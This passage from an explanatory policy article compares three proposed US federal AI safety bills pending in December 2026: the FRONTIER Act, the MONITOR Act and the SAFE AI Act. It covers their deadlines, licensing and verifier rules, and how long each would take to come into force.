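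The FRONTIER Act, at the other extreme, would require an official to publish minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment, even if no one yet knew which practices worked. A yearly review would let the official correct the first attempt. But the deadline would still shift much of the haste from Congress to a new office, which would have to hire its staff in the same six months.

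Missing the deadline would affect the verifier's duties more than the framework requirements. The bill itself lists what a framework must contain, so large developers would still have something to follow. But the verifier's duties don't begin until a year after the official licenses the first verifier, which can't happen until the licensing rules exist. Even if everything went to plan, no very large developer would need a verifier for about 18 months, and if nobody wrote the rules, the requirement would never start.

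### Three proposals in December 2026

None of the federal proposals had become law by December 4, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the July bill, with three sponsors from each party, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 and was still pending there when the page was last updated. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must start again.

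Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two rival bills have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which means the revised FRONTIER Act has dropped the most disputed clause of its July version. Obernolte, its Republican co-leader, isn't formally on the new bill. The revised act still has the most open duties of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

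The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in a December 3 press release carried by Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they would know beforehand whether the release was allowed. A licence also reduces under-inclusion among the models it covers, because the regulator examines each one before it reaches the public. The drawback is delay, which depends on staffing, and training examiners takes longer than the week in which Congress can enact a licence requirement. If developers submitted 40 models a year and one team needed six weeks for each, the regulator would need nearly five teams to keep up.

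The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline on November 19 and asked for comments. Representative Don Beyer said in the announcement that Congress had to act swiftly and also "get it right" (Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, even internal, and would hold the models to government standards.

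It also combines the two forms in an unusual way. The regulator could make a company specify "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" of its models and then keep to them. Congress would give the regulator an open-ended power, and each company would end up with its own fixed limit, so Congress wouldn't have to choose one number for the whole industry in a hurry. But someone would still have to decide how to measure growth in capabilities, which OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about that same week.

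Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. On the slower estimate, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a quarter of its initial level in that time. The executive branch can move much faster. A White House body called the SI Force had just told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

Leaving the details to a regulator that doesn't exist yet causes some delay, but not every duty has to wait for the regulator. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would begin almost immediately. The July FRONTIER Act set no starting date for its emergency orders or for the report that comes with each new model, because the bill already specified what those required. It gave companies a year to write their frameworks and longer to find verifiers.
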